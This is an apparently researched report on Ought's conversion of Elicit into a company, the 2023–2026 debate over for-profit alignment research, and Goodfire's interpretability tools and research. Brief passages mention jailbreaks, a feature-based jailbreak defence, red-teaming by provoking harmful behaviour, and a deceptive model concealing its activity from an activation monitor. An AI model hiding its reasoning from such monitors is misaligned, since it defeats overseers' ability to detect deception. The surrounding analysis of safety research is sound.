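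Ought kept shares in Elicit. The board wrote that the value of this stake made the sale prudent for Ought even in narrowly financial terms, which suggests that shares were a large part of the price. It did not announce the size of the stake or the result of the valuation. Ought's total assets in February 2024 were just under $2 million, so any value it recorded for the shares was below that.

Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year of the sale, although its spending exceeded its income by only about $250,000. The figures on ProPublica don't show what caused the other $3.5 million of the decline. It might have been a repayment of FTX money, a transfer to Elicit or a fall in the value of something Ought owned, and donors would view these very differently.

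The board expected Ought to do very little for several years. If Elicit made money for its shareholders, the charity might start work again.

### Elicit as a company

On the same day, Elicit announced a $9 million seed round led by the technology fund Fifty Years. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and people with a background in alignment. More than 200,000 researchers a month were using the product by then. The company said it would spend the money on the product and the team, and it was looking for product managers and software engineers.

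In February 2025 Elicit raised a further $22 million to expand beyond academia, in a Series A led by Spark Capital and Footwork that valued it at $100 million. It reported more than 400,000 users a month and said its corporate customers included the consulting firm VDI/VDE. The company news on Elicit's blog listed no later round as of June 2026.

By autumn 2026 Elicit was advertising to drug companies, medical device makers, governments and consumer goods firms. It claimed more than five million researchers as users, which appears to be a cumulative total and so can't be compared with the earlier monthly figures. In August it had launched a research agent that gathers evidence from papers, clinical trials and a customer's own documents and turns it into reports, tables or slides. Elicit discloses user numbers much more readily than revenue, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to covering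 its costs.

Alignment has become a small part of what the company publishes. In October 2023 a post on Elicit's blog named two contributions to AI safety: improving how people reason and pioneering process supervision. In January 2025 another post argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, could not produce intelligence that was safe in the long run. But all eight releases on the home page from the end of June to the end of September 2026 concern product features or performance tests, including a benchmark for drug development decisions.

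Some of the original idea survives in the product. Elicit links each claim its AI makes to a sentence in the source, so a user can check whether the source supports the claim. This is useful to a pharmaceutical company and is a modest form of process supervision. But the user cannot check why the system chose that source or what it left out, and so can miss the kind of selection error that misled the judges of the film reviews.

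Ought had moved from experiments to a product while it was still funded by grants, and its staff were already describing Elicit as their way of pursuing the mission 17 months before the sale, so investors don't explain the whole change. Equity funding does seem to have determined what came next. A charity could have kept Elicit mainly for academics and alignment researchers, but a company valued at $100 million needs customers with larger budgets.

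### Does a better research tool make AI safer?

Ought's staff argued in 2022 that AI would greatly improve some kind of thinking, and that it would be better for the gains to go to research and planning than to persuasion or military robots. They hoped that cheap, careful reasoning would help people notice the unintended consequences of their actions. It could also help alignment researchers directly.

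The reader who had asked about commercial success also raised the concern that a research tool would help people build more powerful AI. The staff answered that if Elicit became useful enough to speed up that work a lot, it would be just as useful for safety, and that they would favour safety researchers. They admitted they were not yet doing this very well.

Speeding up safety research and other research equally may not be enough. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away and the methods for making it safe will take 12. A tool that doubles the speed of all research cuts these times to five and six years. Safety still comes too late, though by one year instead of two, and legislators, whose work the tool does not speed up, have half as long to act. In this example, the safety methods are ready in time only if the tool speeds up safety research at least 1.2 times as much as other research.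 Ought's reply gives a reason to think that the benefits and harms would grow together, but it doesn't establish which would be larger.

Elicit's later course has weakened both the argument and the objection. Because it sells mainly to drug developers, it probably does little to speed up AI research or to help alignment. Its best claim to have made AI safer would be that other developers copied its way of building systems. Several of them studied feedback on individual steps, but by 2025 Elicit was arguing against the direction the field had taken.

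### Whether donors paid for a start-up

Donors had, in effect, paid for Elicit's seed stage. Ought spent about $4.7 million in the two years to February 2023, when Elicit was its main project, and part of another $2.4 million in the year of the sale. That would be a respectable seed round. The new company therefore started with a working product, an experienced team and 200,000 monthly users, and its first investors took much less risk than the donors had.

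The product is unlikely to have surprised Ought's donors. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support* (2020) explains that when the funder made its first grant, of $525,000 in 2018, it expected Ought to build tools as well as do research, and to move towards applications over time. The grant was for general support, so Ought could spend it as it thought best. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), published less than three months before the sale, records a grant of $358,000 and describes Elicit as what Ought was building. It also mentions Ought's research on process supervision, and a donor who cared mostly about that research has more reason to be disappointed.

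Turning a charity's project into a company is acceptable in itself. Elicit has raised $31 million, more than twice the $14.6 million that Ought received in contributions up to February 2024, and foundations would probably not have paid that much for a literature search tool. The published research and ICE remain free to use. The problem is that the terms are secret. Without knowing the price or the size of the stake, donors cannot check that the charity got fair value and have to trust three board members, who seem to have acted carefully.

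If Ought held 10% of Elicit just before the Series A, its shares were worth between $7.8 million and $10 million on paper afterwards, depending on whether the $100 million valuation included the new money. Ought would have needed a stake of between 15% and 19% to match everything donors had given. Investors with the usual liquidation preference would be paid first in a sale, so if Ought holds common stock, a price below $31 million could leave it with nothing. Even a valuable stake will fund little research until Elicit pays dividends or goes public, or someone buys the company or Ought's shares.

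## The argument over for-profit alignment research, 2023–2026

On 14 December 2023, less than three months after Elicit became a company, Eric Ho posted a list of businesses that might help align AI. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million, and had left it that year because he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Founders, researchers and grantmakers kept arguing about such businesses until 2026, mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and by then several of them were running one.

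In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), Ho suggested software for testing language models, audits, tools for monitoring models in use, and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weak points. Ho also suggested interpretability software, the business of Goodfire, which Ho later co-founded. Ho acknowledged that the frontier labs wanted red-teaming but were a small market, that auditors would compete with nonprofits that worked for free, and that monitoring tools would mostly catch mundane faults. Ho expected many companies to start with everyday problems and take on long-term risks later.

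### Whether companies can raise more

The fullest case for companies is *AI Safety Needs Startups* (March 2026), which Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby wrote for BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI risk. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest safety grantmakers give in a year. Austin Chen, who runs the nonprofit funding platform Manifund, estimated in *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) that the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe.

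The $190 billion went to AI companies of every kind, so a safety company can't count on any particular share. BlueDot argues that a company that loses one investor can find another as long as it has "a strong business case". Conjecture could not raise enough for its plans in 2023, when it had little revenue.

By analogy with finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all spending on AI would go to risk and compliance. As a rough illustration, if spending on AI is $300 billion a year and 5% of it, or $15 billion, goes to companies that sell safety, they could match $300 million of grants by putting 2% of their revenue into research that helps to align future systems. The argument for for-profit alignment research can therefore succeed even if no customer knowingly buys such research. But the companies must have a reason to spend that 2%, and a competitor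 that spends nothing on the research can charge less.

Grants may also become less scarce. *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026) urged founders to consider a company first. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy replied that a large increase in donations might be coming, which could make the near future the easiest time ever to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol N doubted that more money would help much, since the big funders might be holding back mainly for fear of backing bad projects. Chen, the essay's second author, complained that two funders would each ask why the other wasn't paying, leaving an applicant waiting for months.

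Carol N and Austin also compared the two forms numerically. A donor who pays 37% tax and can deduct a gift can give 1/(1 − 0.37) = 1.59 times as much for the same personal cost, a 59% advantage for the nonprofit. They thought an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth more to a founder. Their arithmetic is right if the alternative is staying the same size, because the average gain is then 0.1 × 9, or 90%. But they assume that an organisation's usefulness grows in proportion to its size, which critics of for-profit research dispute.

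Donors and investors can also work together. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure (2026) pointed out that a charity may buy shares in a company or pay for its services. They were advertising a 12-week programme that offers founders $100,000 and a SAFE. Chen suggested that large foundations should pay prizes for good work once it is done, while investors fund the companies that try to win them. This would create a buyer for research that no business wants. Investors would have to trust the foundations to recognise good alignment research and pay for it.

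### Speed and direction

The second premise is that companies put money to use faster. They can offer shares to their staff, which nonprofits can't, and Ho thought they would attract people who would otherwise not work on the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *The case for AGI safety products* that computing becomes a larger part of the cost of safety research as AI systems design and run more of the experiments. He expected that a group could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture investors would supply the money sooner than foundations would.

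Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, set out the main objection in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*. Woods argued that an organisation's speed is useless if it is heading in the wrong direction. Woods thought that grantmakers and customers both distort a founder's choices, but that customers do so more. A grantmaker usually wants to improve the world, so a nonprofit drifts only towards that grantmaker's opinion of how to do it, whereas a customer usually wants to solve a problem of its own. Woods therefore advised founders to try for grants first, and to start a company if their work was expensive and the few funders who could afford it had refused.

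In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), the software consultancy AE Studio called for many more such companies. It said that most would fail but that the successes would matter a great deal. A commenter replied that founders often copy investors' appetite for risk without having their protection. A fund that backs ten companies can survive seven failures, but a founder has only one company. This objection is stronger for founders than for the field, which can withstand many failed attempts as long as they do no harm and leave something others can use.

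Companies have reasons to keep their findings secret, which may leave less for others to use. BlueDot answered that the alternative to secret research is no research. This holds only if companies bring new people and money into the field. If they hire researchers who would have published the same work at a nonprofit, the field is worse off.

### What customers can tell a researcher

Dave Orr, who had long experience with nonprofit boards and funders, replied to Woods that charities easily spend years on work that changes nothing. He said that their results are hard to measure and that funders review their work about once a year, whereas a business learns from its customers almost at once. BlueDot made the same point about revenue and called mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was poor.

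In reply, Orr was told that customers report whether a product helps with their immediate problems, not whether it makes AI safer. Orr then argued that a test for whether AI agents can act on their own achieves nothing if no AI company adopts it, so selling it is part of the job. The reply was that the test might have nothing to do with the dangers it was meant to detect, and the seller would still feel that things were going well. Both points are correct, because a sale shows that someone wanted the test but not that it measures the right thing. Elicit's users could likewise tell the company whether its summaries were useful, but not whether splitting a task into steps would keep a much more capable system honest.

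AE Studio admitted in a footnote to its post that a founder who relies on customers is grounded in "society's perception of reality" rather than in reality itself. It thought this limitation was often worth accepting, because a researcher who works on the whole alignment problem may get no feedback at all.

In a 2023 comment on Ho's list, Hobbhahn had described how customers can draw a group away from its original work. A group that wants to test the most advanced models finds that few companies make them, but many businesses will pay for tests of ordinary systems. It moves its best people to the paying work, which may be necessary for survival. Going back then becomes difficult, because some of its investors came only for the product and some of its new staff only want to build products. Hobbhahn feared that each step would be easy to justify at the time. Someone replied that research without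 profits needs other funding, and asked whether the alternative was to do alignment work at night after a day job.

Investors may influence a company before it has any customers. In the comments on its post, AE Studio agreed that founders could end up optimising for what appeals to investors. It hoped for investors with longer horizons, and proposed that safety companies hold small amounts of one another's shares, so that founders who took long shots would gain if any of the companies succeeded. BlueDot responded to the general worry about such incentives by saying that researchers on grants also chase prestigious publications and try to please their funders. Conjecture's founders, for example, had steered their research towards what grantmakers would like.

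When he wrote in favour of safety products, Hobbhahn was turning Apollo into a public benefit corporation that would sell monitoring tools. He still thought most of his earlier objections applied, and warned that his own reasoning might be motivated. His argument depends on future systems resembling present ones closely enough for today's tools to work on them, and on the problem customers pay to solve resembling the dangerous one. He thought both conditions were plausible for monitoring, interpretability and computer security, but that theoretical research and most AI governance work should stay out of companies. He was less sure that his argument applied to superintelligent systems than to AI that could automate safety research.

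### Whether safety has to be in a product

BlueDot compares AI with card payments. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, each of which can stop fraud. A request to an AI application may likewise pass through filters and monitoring software as well as the model, so a company that supplies one of these layers can add a safety check without waiting for a frontier lab. A manager who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may still buy the check because it prevents ordinary mistakes. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that is already for sale.

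The historical examples in BlueDot's essay are good evidence that companies can distribute a safety technology, but weak evidence that a new company can fund the research by selling the technology. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt and gave away the patent. WhatsApp brought encryption to billions of people, but it used cryptography that was already mature. Both were established companies with another product to sell.

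Demand for safety work may come mainly from the law. *Why AI Safety Should Be For-Profit*, an essay from April 2026, argues that companies invest in safety when harm becomes expensive. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, announced new safety features only after families sued it over the suicides of young users. Such lawsuits help businesses that prevent harms people already sue over. But a company that hopes to prevent a new kind of disaster has no earlier lawsuits to show its customers, and would need a regulator to act in advance.

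The investor Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator whose Safe AI Fund backs safety companies, predicts in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety will become an industry, as cybersecurity did. But he writes that misaligned systems and some other grave dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and he wants public money and sustained research for those.

Hobbhahn argues that safety products need founders who care about safety because founders who want only to make money would probably arrive years later and build for failures that had already happened. BlueDot adds that markets leave obvious gaps for a long time. Both arguments are reasonable, but they justify mission-driven founders only while those founders remain willing to build products before customers ask for them.

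### Whether the work speeds up AI

Tools that make models more reliable also make them more useful. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that alignment work can increase an AI system's value instead of adding to its cost. Another reader, who was thinking of building safety monitors, worried that if businesses use AI less because it is unreliable, a good monitor would make AI more profitable and bring more money to the companies that train it. The reader proposed asking whether an AI company that cared only about profit would build the same product. Apollo considered the issue before deciding to make monitors. It expected them to make commercial uses of AI somewhat more effective, but to add very little to the work of the hundreds of people at frontier labs who improve the models full time.

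Readers of BlueDot's essay broadened the objection. One thought that AI's mistakes were an important brake on its development, and that labs would treat each new alignment technique as permission to go faster. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, and that labs would keep racing without such techniques. Another reader said that safety companies almost always end up making things worse. One of the essay's authors knew of too few examples to call this a pattern, though he accepted that Anthropic had begun as a safety company and was now speeding up AI.

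Vaniver, a co-author of the AE Studio post, estimated in a comment on *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* that voluntary restraint by people worried about AI slows capabilities development by at most 5% and probably halves progress on safety. If dangerous AI would take 10 years without restraint and the methods for making it safe would take 12, on his figures restraint would lengthen these times to about 10.5 and 24 years. The estimate is a guess, but restraint widens the gap whenever it slows safety by a larger percentage than capabilities. The estimate also describes the whole field, so it can't be used to justify a particular company whose product mostly makes AI more capable.

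### A bank's error checker and research on future deception

The case for companies applies much better to building a tool that checks a language model's work for a bank than to studying how to detect deception in models far more capable than any that exist. The bank might use a model to summarise loan contracts, and buy the tool to warn its staff when a figure in the summary does not match the contract. A researcher studying deception might train small models to hide what they are doing and look for signs of it in their activations.

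| Premise | The bank's error checker | Research on future deception |
|---|---|---|
| Venture money is available | Yes, because the bank's fees give investors something to value | Only from investors who expect a later market or a sale to a frontier lab |
| A company can grow faster | Yes, because new customers pay for more staff | In part: money buys computing, but nobody knows which method deserves it |
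| Customers give useful feedback | Yes, within weeks, because staff can confirm each error | No, because the models that would test the method do not exist |
| Safety must be in a product | Yes, because a warning has to reach the person reading the summary | Not yet, though developers would eventually have to use the method |

The error checker could still help the researcher. If it works by reading the model's activations, the company may learn how to monitor large models cheaply and reliably, which it would also need to do to detect deception. If it only compares the numbers in two documents, the company will learn very little about detecting deception. The bank has no reason to prefer the first design unless it catches more errors for the price. Even a checker that reads activations well may miss deception, because a deceptive model might conceal what it is doing, unlike a model that makes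 an honest mistake.

An alignment researcher's best chance of raising venture money may be the prospect of selling the whole company. A commenter on the AE Studio post argued that if superintelligence is three to five years away, the largest AI companies will soon be desperate for alignment staff and techniques. Investors could then profit from the sale of a company that never had a customer. The commenter noted that the prospect of a sale gives the company a reason not to publish everything it finds. A sale would also let the buyer decide what happens to the research.

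### What each side expected

Ho and AE Studio expected companies to start with small commercial problems and move on to larger ones. Ho thought early customers would enable a company to work on long-term risks, while AE Studio thought successful founders and staff would fund the next generation of projects. Hobbhahn later predicted that safety companies worth billions of dollars would probably emerge, with monitoring as the most likely product, but added that nobody had yet confirmed the demand in practice.

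In 2023 Hobbhahn had described the opposite course, in which a company's best people move to the product, its customers are further and further removed from the frontier labs, and its staff find a good reason for every step. If Ho was right, the share of a company's work that concerns future systems should grow, or at least hold steady, after it finds customers, whereas Hobbhahn's account implies that this share should fall even if the company is doing well. Elicit's move towards drug companies fits Hobbhahn's forecast better, although Elicit began turning to a product while it was still part of a charity. Conjecture is a poorer test because it never built as large a business as it had hoped.

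A change of direction does not settle the matter on its own, because BlueDot expects companies to abandon bad ideas and counts this as a benefit. It also matters whether the abandoned research was promising and whether anyone else took it up. The most pessimistic prediction, made in the exchange with Orr under Woods's post, was that the typical for-profit safety company would slightly raise the chance of AI killing everyone, while the typical nonprofit would achieve nothing. Company histories can show what a firm built and sold, but such a small effect on the pace of AI would be almost impossible to detect from them.

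## Goodfire's first product and science partnerships, 2024–2025

Eric Ho founded Goodfire in June 2024, six months after posting his list of ideas for alignment companies. His co-founders were Dan Balsam, the first engineer at Ho's recruiting company, and Tom McGrath, who had helped found the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, McGrath had left Google that March and wanted to start a company that would make interpretability useful.

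In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Ho had thought it was still early for interpretability software. He also advised founders to register as a public benefit corporation and to earn money in a way that fitted their mission. Goodfire registered as one, and selling interpretability tools seems to fit the mission of understanding AI systems about as well as any business could, but only if customers will pay for the same tools that alignment researchers need.

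### The seed round and Series A

In August 2024 Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Deng (2024) wrote in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that the money would expand the engineering and research team and improve the company's core technology. Goodfire promised developers tools to understand, edit and debug their models, and listed reducing catastrophic risks among its aims.

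Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Lightspeed and Anthropic also invested. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire said it would use the money to expand its research and to develop its product, Ember, with customers. It also promised research on image, reasoning and scientific models.

Contrary Research puts the valuation at $200 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought a quarter of the company and would need a $2 billion exit to make ten times their investment, even without dilution. Alignment researchers could hardly pay enough in fees to support that price, so Goodfire would need much larger customers.

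### How Ember worked

Goodfire released a preview of its first product, Ember, in September 2024 and the full product that December. Ember was an online service that ran two of Meta's openly available language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and let developers control the models' internal activity. According to Contrary Research, it cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger.

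To prepare each model, Goodfire ran it on conversations from a public collection of a million chatbot exchanges, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite them as features. In the larger model, an average of about 121 features were active on each token. Features don't come with names, so Goodfire showed Anthropic's model Claude passages in which a feature was active, asked what they had in common, and used the answer as the feature's label.

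A developer could then search the labels for the behaviour they wanted. They could also supply two sets of example conversations, with and without the behaviour, and Ember would rank the features that distinguished them. A tool called Auto Steer chose the features and their strengths from a short description alone.

The final step was to raise or lower the feature. McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, describes how this worked in the preview. If d is the feature's direction in the autoencoder, f its current strength and f′ the strength the developer wants, the model's activations x become

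x′ = x + (f′ − f) · d

The model then runs its remaining layers on x′ instead of x. Anything in x that the autoencoder failed to capture stays unchanged, so reconstruction errors don't damage the output.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* gives an example in which the model describes the Andromeda Galaxy at increasing strengths of a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appears. At about 0.5, the whole style changes. At 0.6, most of the facts are still right, but the galaxy's size is wrong. By 1.0, many facts are wrong, and the model gives astronomical quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim is false, but the answer still received a high score from Claude, which Goodfire used to rate style and coherence.

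### What steering cost the model

Goodfire did not know why steering damaged the model's recall of facts. Steering also had to work better than prompting, because a developer who wants the model to act like a pirate can ask for that in the prompt.

Auto Steer did worse overall in an outside test. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) gave both Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They tried to make the models answer in each of 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or misleading, either through the prompt or with Auto Steer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer's style and coherence.

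| | 8B, prompt | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, prompt | 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Auto Steer produced somewhat more of the requested style but greatly reduced accuracy. When it steered the smaller model towards an educational style, accuracy fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The test was a hard one, since few people would want a humorous style in exam answers. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it in the required format, so some of the drop may reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. A developer who set the strength by hand might have found a better compromise. But the pirate example shows the same pattern, even though Goodfire chose the feature and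 strengths itself.

McGrath had already reported other limits in the preview. Some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had almost no effect. He suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so that an autoencoder on one layer finds only part of them. The autoencoder also tended to learn several near-copies of the same feature. The standard penalty on active features does not discourage this, because two features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Strengthening one copy was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several. This is a drawback for alignment, which more often aims to remove a behaviour than to add one.

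### What became of Ember

In April 2025, Goodfire began using the name Ember for a platform that covered many kinds of models. One addition, Paint with Ember, let users edit pictures by placing features on a grid. In August, Contrary Research reported that the amount of text Ember processed was nearly tripling every month, but gave no starting figure. Later in the year, Goodfire claimed in its *Customer Stories* that businesses were using the platform in production.

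In October 2025 Goodfire reported one such use, at the Japanese internet company Rakuten. The system read the model's features to detect personal information but did not steer the model. Reading features does not change the model's activations, so it avoids the damage that Sprejer and colleagues measured.

By February 2026, 14 months after the launch, Goodfire had deprecated the original interface and programming service. The company gave no reason in its notice, but a service that customers could often replace with a line in a prompt would be hard to sell. Researchers with enough hardware can still use the autoencoders, which Goodfire made free to download in January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

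### Why a DNA model

Scientific models gave Goodfire a market where it did not have to compete with prompting. If a model reads and writes only DNA, nobody can ask it in English for a protein of a certain shape, and a biologist can't tell what its output means at a glance. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* adds that some scientific models outperform older methods, and so may have learned something that scientists don't yet know. They may equally have memorised shortcuts that fail on new cases, and a hospital would want to find that out before relying on such a model.

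The main case was Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that builds AI models for biology. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on more than nine trillion letters from organisms of every kind. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version and announced the results with Arc in February 2025.

Labelling the features took a different method, because a language model can't look at a string of DNA letters and say what they have in common. Mukherjee, in a blog post about the method, explains that the researchers started with a concept the model ought to have learned and searched for the matching feature. To find features for coding DNA, the stretches that contain instructions for proteins, they took a long piece of DNA and calculated

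difference = average strength in coding DNA − average strength in other DNA

for each of the 32,768 features, and kept the ten or so with the largest differences. The subtraction matters. Suppose that a feature for bacterial DNA has an average strength of 5 everywhere in a bacterium's genome, while a feature for coding DNA averages 3 inside genes and 0.2 outside. Looking only inside genes, the bacterial feature comes first. After the subtraction it scores 0 and the coding feature scores 2.8.

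Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* lists features for coding DNA, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Other features were active on DNA that codes for particular shapes within a protein, such as helices, although the model had not been trained on proteins.

### How well the Evo 2 findings held up

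Goodfire and Arc checked the features against genomes that biologists had already annotated. They used a form of the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active on most examples of a concept and on little else. For one region of the *E. coli* genome, they also laid the protein-shape features over a structure predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets anyone compare features with annotations in 100 bacterial genomes.

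These checks are stronger than most that researchers can make on a language model, where no agreed map of concepts exists. They mainly confirm that the model had learned things biologists already knew, as expected from a search that starts with known concepts. Goodfire had only early results from steering Evo 2 to design new proteins, and found this much more complicated than steering a language model.

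In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 confirmed prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a small classifier the researchers trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional software. The feature's score is impressive given that nobody trained it to find prophages, and it shows that the autoencoder had found something real. For biologists who only want to find prophages, the best conventional software is still the better tool.

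In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2 also represents how closely species are related. The company's researchers sampled DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria and averaged the model's activations for each. They then looked for a small set of directions in which the angle between two species' averages matched their evolutionary distance. With ten directions, the correlation between angle and distance was 0.98, and about 0.9 for branches of the evolutionary tree left out of the fitting.

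Two participants in ARENA, a training programme that Conjecture had once hosted, tried to repeat this in four and a half days with one graphics processor. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports the same general pattern but a correlation of only 0.504 on the species used for fitting. The participants suspected that their choice of species had weakened the result, because they had taken the species from three files of Evo 2's training data without checking that these covered the evolutionary tree evenly. Goodfire had not said exactly which species it used. Its finding is probably right in outline, but the strength of the pattern will remain uncertain until someone repeats the work with a better sample.

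### Other partners, and who paid

Goodfire announced a partnership with the materials science company Radical AI in July 2025. That September, it announced another with the Mayo Clinic, on models of the human genome and other genomic data. Goodfire also examined the inner workings of Pleiades, a model it used to study Alzheimer's disease, and the results suggested that the lengths of DNA fragments circulating in the body could help detect the disease. In January 2026, Goodfire published a pilot study in which a simple test based on fragment lengths scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so the test could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to excellent.

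Goodfire presented its Evo 2 work with Arc as a collaboration, and how much Arc paid, if anything, is not public. Other clients were paying well by 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the introduction to an interview with Balsam, says that research engagements in which Goodfire's engineers work closely with the client can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million engagement would pay five people $200,000 each for a year. Outsiders don't know how many engagements Goodfire had in 2025, so they can't tell how much of the research was funded by customers. Investors, who had put in $57 million, probably paid for most of it.

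### How much of it was alignment research

A useful test of Goodfire's work is whether it would help someone find out if a capable language model is deceiving its users. Work that studies unwanted behaviour in such models counts as alignment research. Work on other questions counts as useful interpretability if its methods or findings would carry over to that problem.

By this test, alignment research was a small part of Goodfire's work. Ember's launch included a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. When the model's features matched a jailbreak, the defence turned up the feature for refusing. Goodfire also worked with the testing company Haize Labs to find a model's weak points by using features to provoke harmful behaviour. Goodfire published at least a dozen research posts between September 2024 and November 2025. Only one was mainly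 about unwanted behaviour, and it covered exposing rare behaviours by amplifying the difference between models.

Useful interpretability was a much larger part. Seven of those posts were about how language models work, including one on parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. Outsiders also used Goodfire's tools, including more than 200 researchers at a hackathon in November 2024 and Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, an early user of Ember. Even the finding that Auto Steer damages accuracy is useful to alignment researchers, and Sprejer and colleagues could make it because Goodfire had made the method available to others.

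The work on Evo 2 is harder to classify. A feature for prophages does not help detect a deceptive chatbot, but the search that found features for coding DNA would work just as well on a language model, and Mukherjee suggests using it to find features for unsafe code. Goodfire could also check its methods against the known tree of bacterial species. From that work it concluded that sparse autoencoders, the basis of its first product, do not capture curved structures of this kind well. Language models also contain curved structures, for example for dates, so this conclusion matters as much to alignment researchers as to biologists.

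The Alzheimer's study, the picture editor and an Ember demonstration that sorted financial news into good and bad were not alignment research and were of little use to it. They may still be worthwhile, and the medical work could prove more valuable than anything else the company did in these years.

By the end of 2025 Goodfire's named partners included a hospital group, a materials company and an online retailer. This looks more like the drift away from the frontier labs that Hobbhahn had predicted than the move towards long-term risks that Ho had expected. Goodfire's research had only partly shifted towards its customers' needs. In November 2025 it was still publishing general work on language models, including a study of how they memorise text, which it could afford because investors had already provided the money.

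## Goodfire in 2026: training with interpretability, a billion-dollar valuation and OpenAI

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B that valued it at $1.25 billion, about six times its reported valuation the previous April. B Capital, which Goodfire had listed as a Series A investor, led the round. Salesforce's investment arm and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. The money would fund Goodfire's platform and interpretability research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

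In its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire called the platform a "model design environment", which its staff use for research and share with customers. One of the platform's two purposes was the scientific work of 2025, on models of DNA and disease. The other was a new one that Goodfire called intentional design, which means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training.

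If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company and need an exit at $12.5 billion to make ten times their investment, even without dilution. Research engagements with hospitals and materials companies would be unlikely to support that price. If a buyer would pay ten times Goodfire's yearly revenue, the company would need 125 engagements a year at $1 million each to justify even the February valuation. A company that trains large models could pay far more for a way to train them better, so intentional design had obvious commercial appeal. It also drew the strongest criticism Goodfire had yet faced from people who work on AI safety.

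### Choosing what a model learns

A model learns from an example through the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. The training program then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. Developers choose the examples, but each one teaches the model many things at once.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, illustrates this in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) with a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gave each feature of a sparse autoencoder a score:

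score = average over tokens of f · (d · g)

Here f is the feature's strength on a token, d is its direction, and g is the gradient for the model's activations there. The product d · g measures how far the gradient lies along the feature's direction. If the arithmetic feature has a strength of 2 and a product of 0.3 on a token, it scores 0.6. If a pirate feature has a strength of 4 and a product of 0.5 on the same token, it scores 2, so the model learns more about pirates than about arithmetic from that token. In Goodfire's example, features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So" also scored highly, although nobody wanted the model to learn either.

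McGrath writes that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient. Positive preventative steering, an earlier method that McGrath names as an inspiration, shows how this can work. During training, researchers add the pirate direction to the model's activations. The model then sounds like a pirate without having learned to, so most of the remaining error comes from the arithmetic, and little is left to drive other changes. After training, the researchers stop adding the direction, and the model no longer talks like a pirate.

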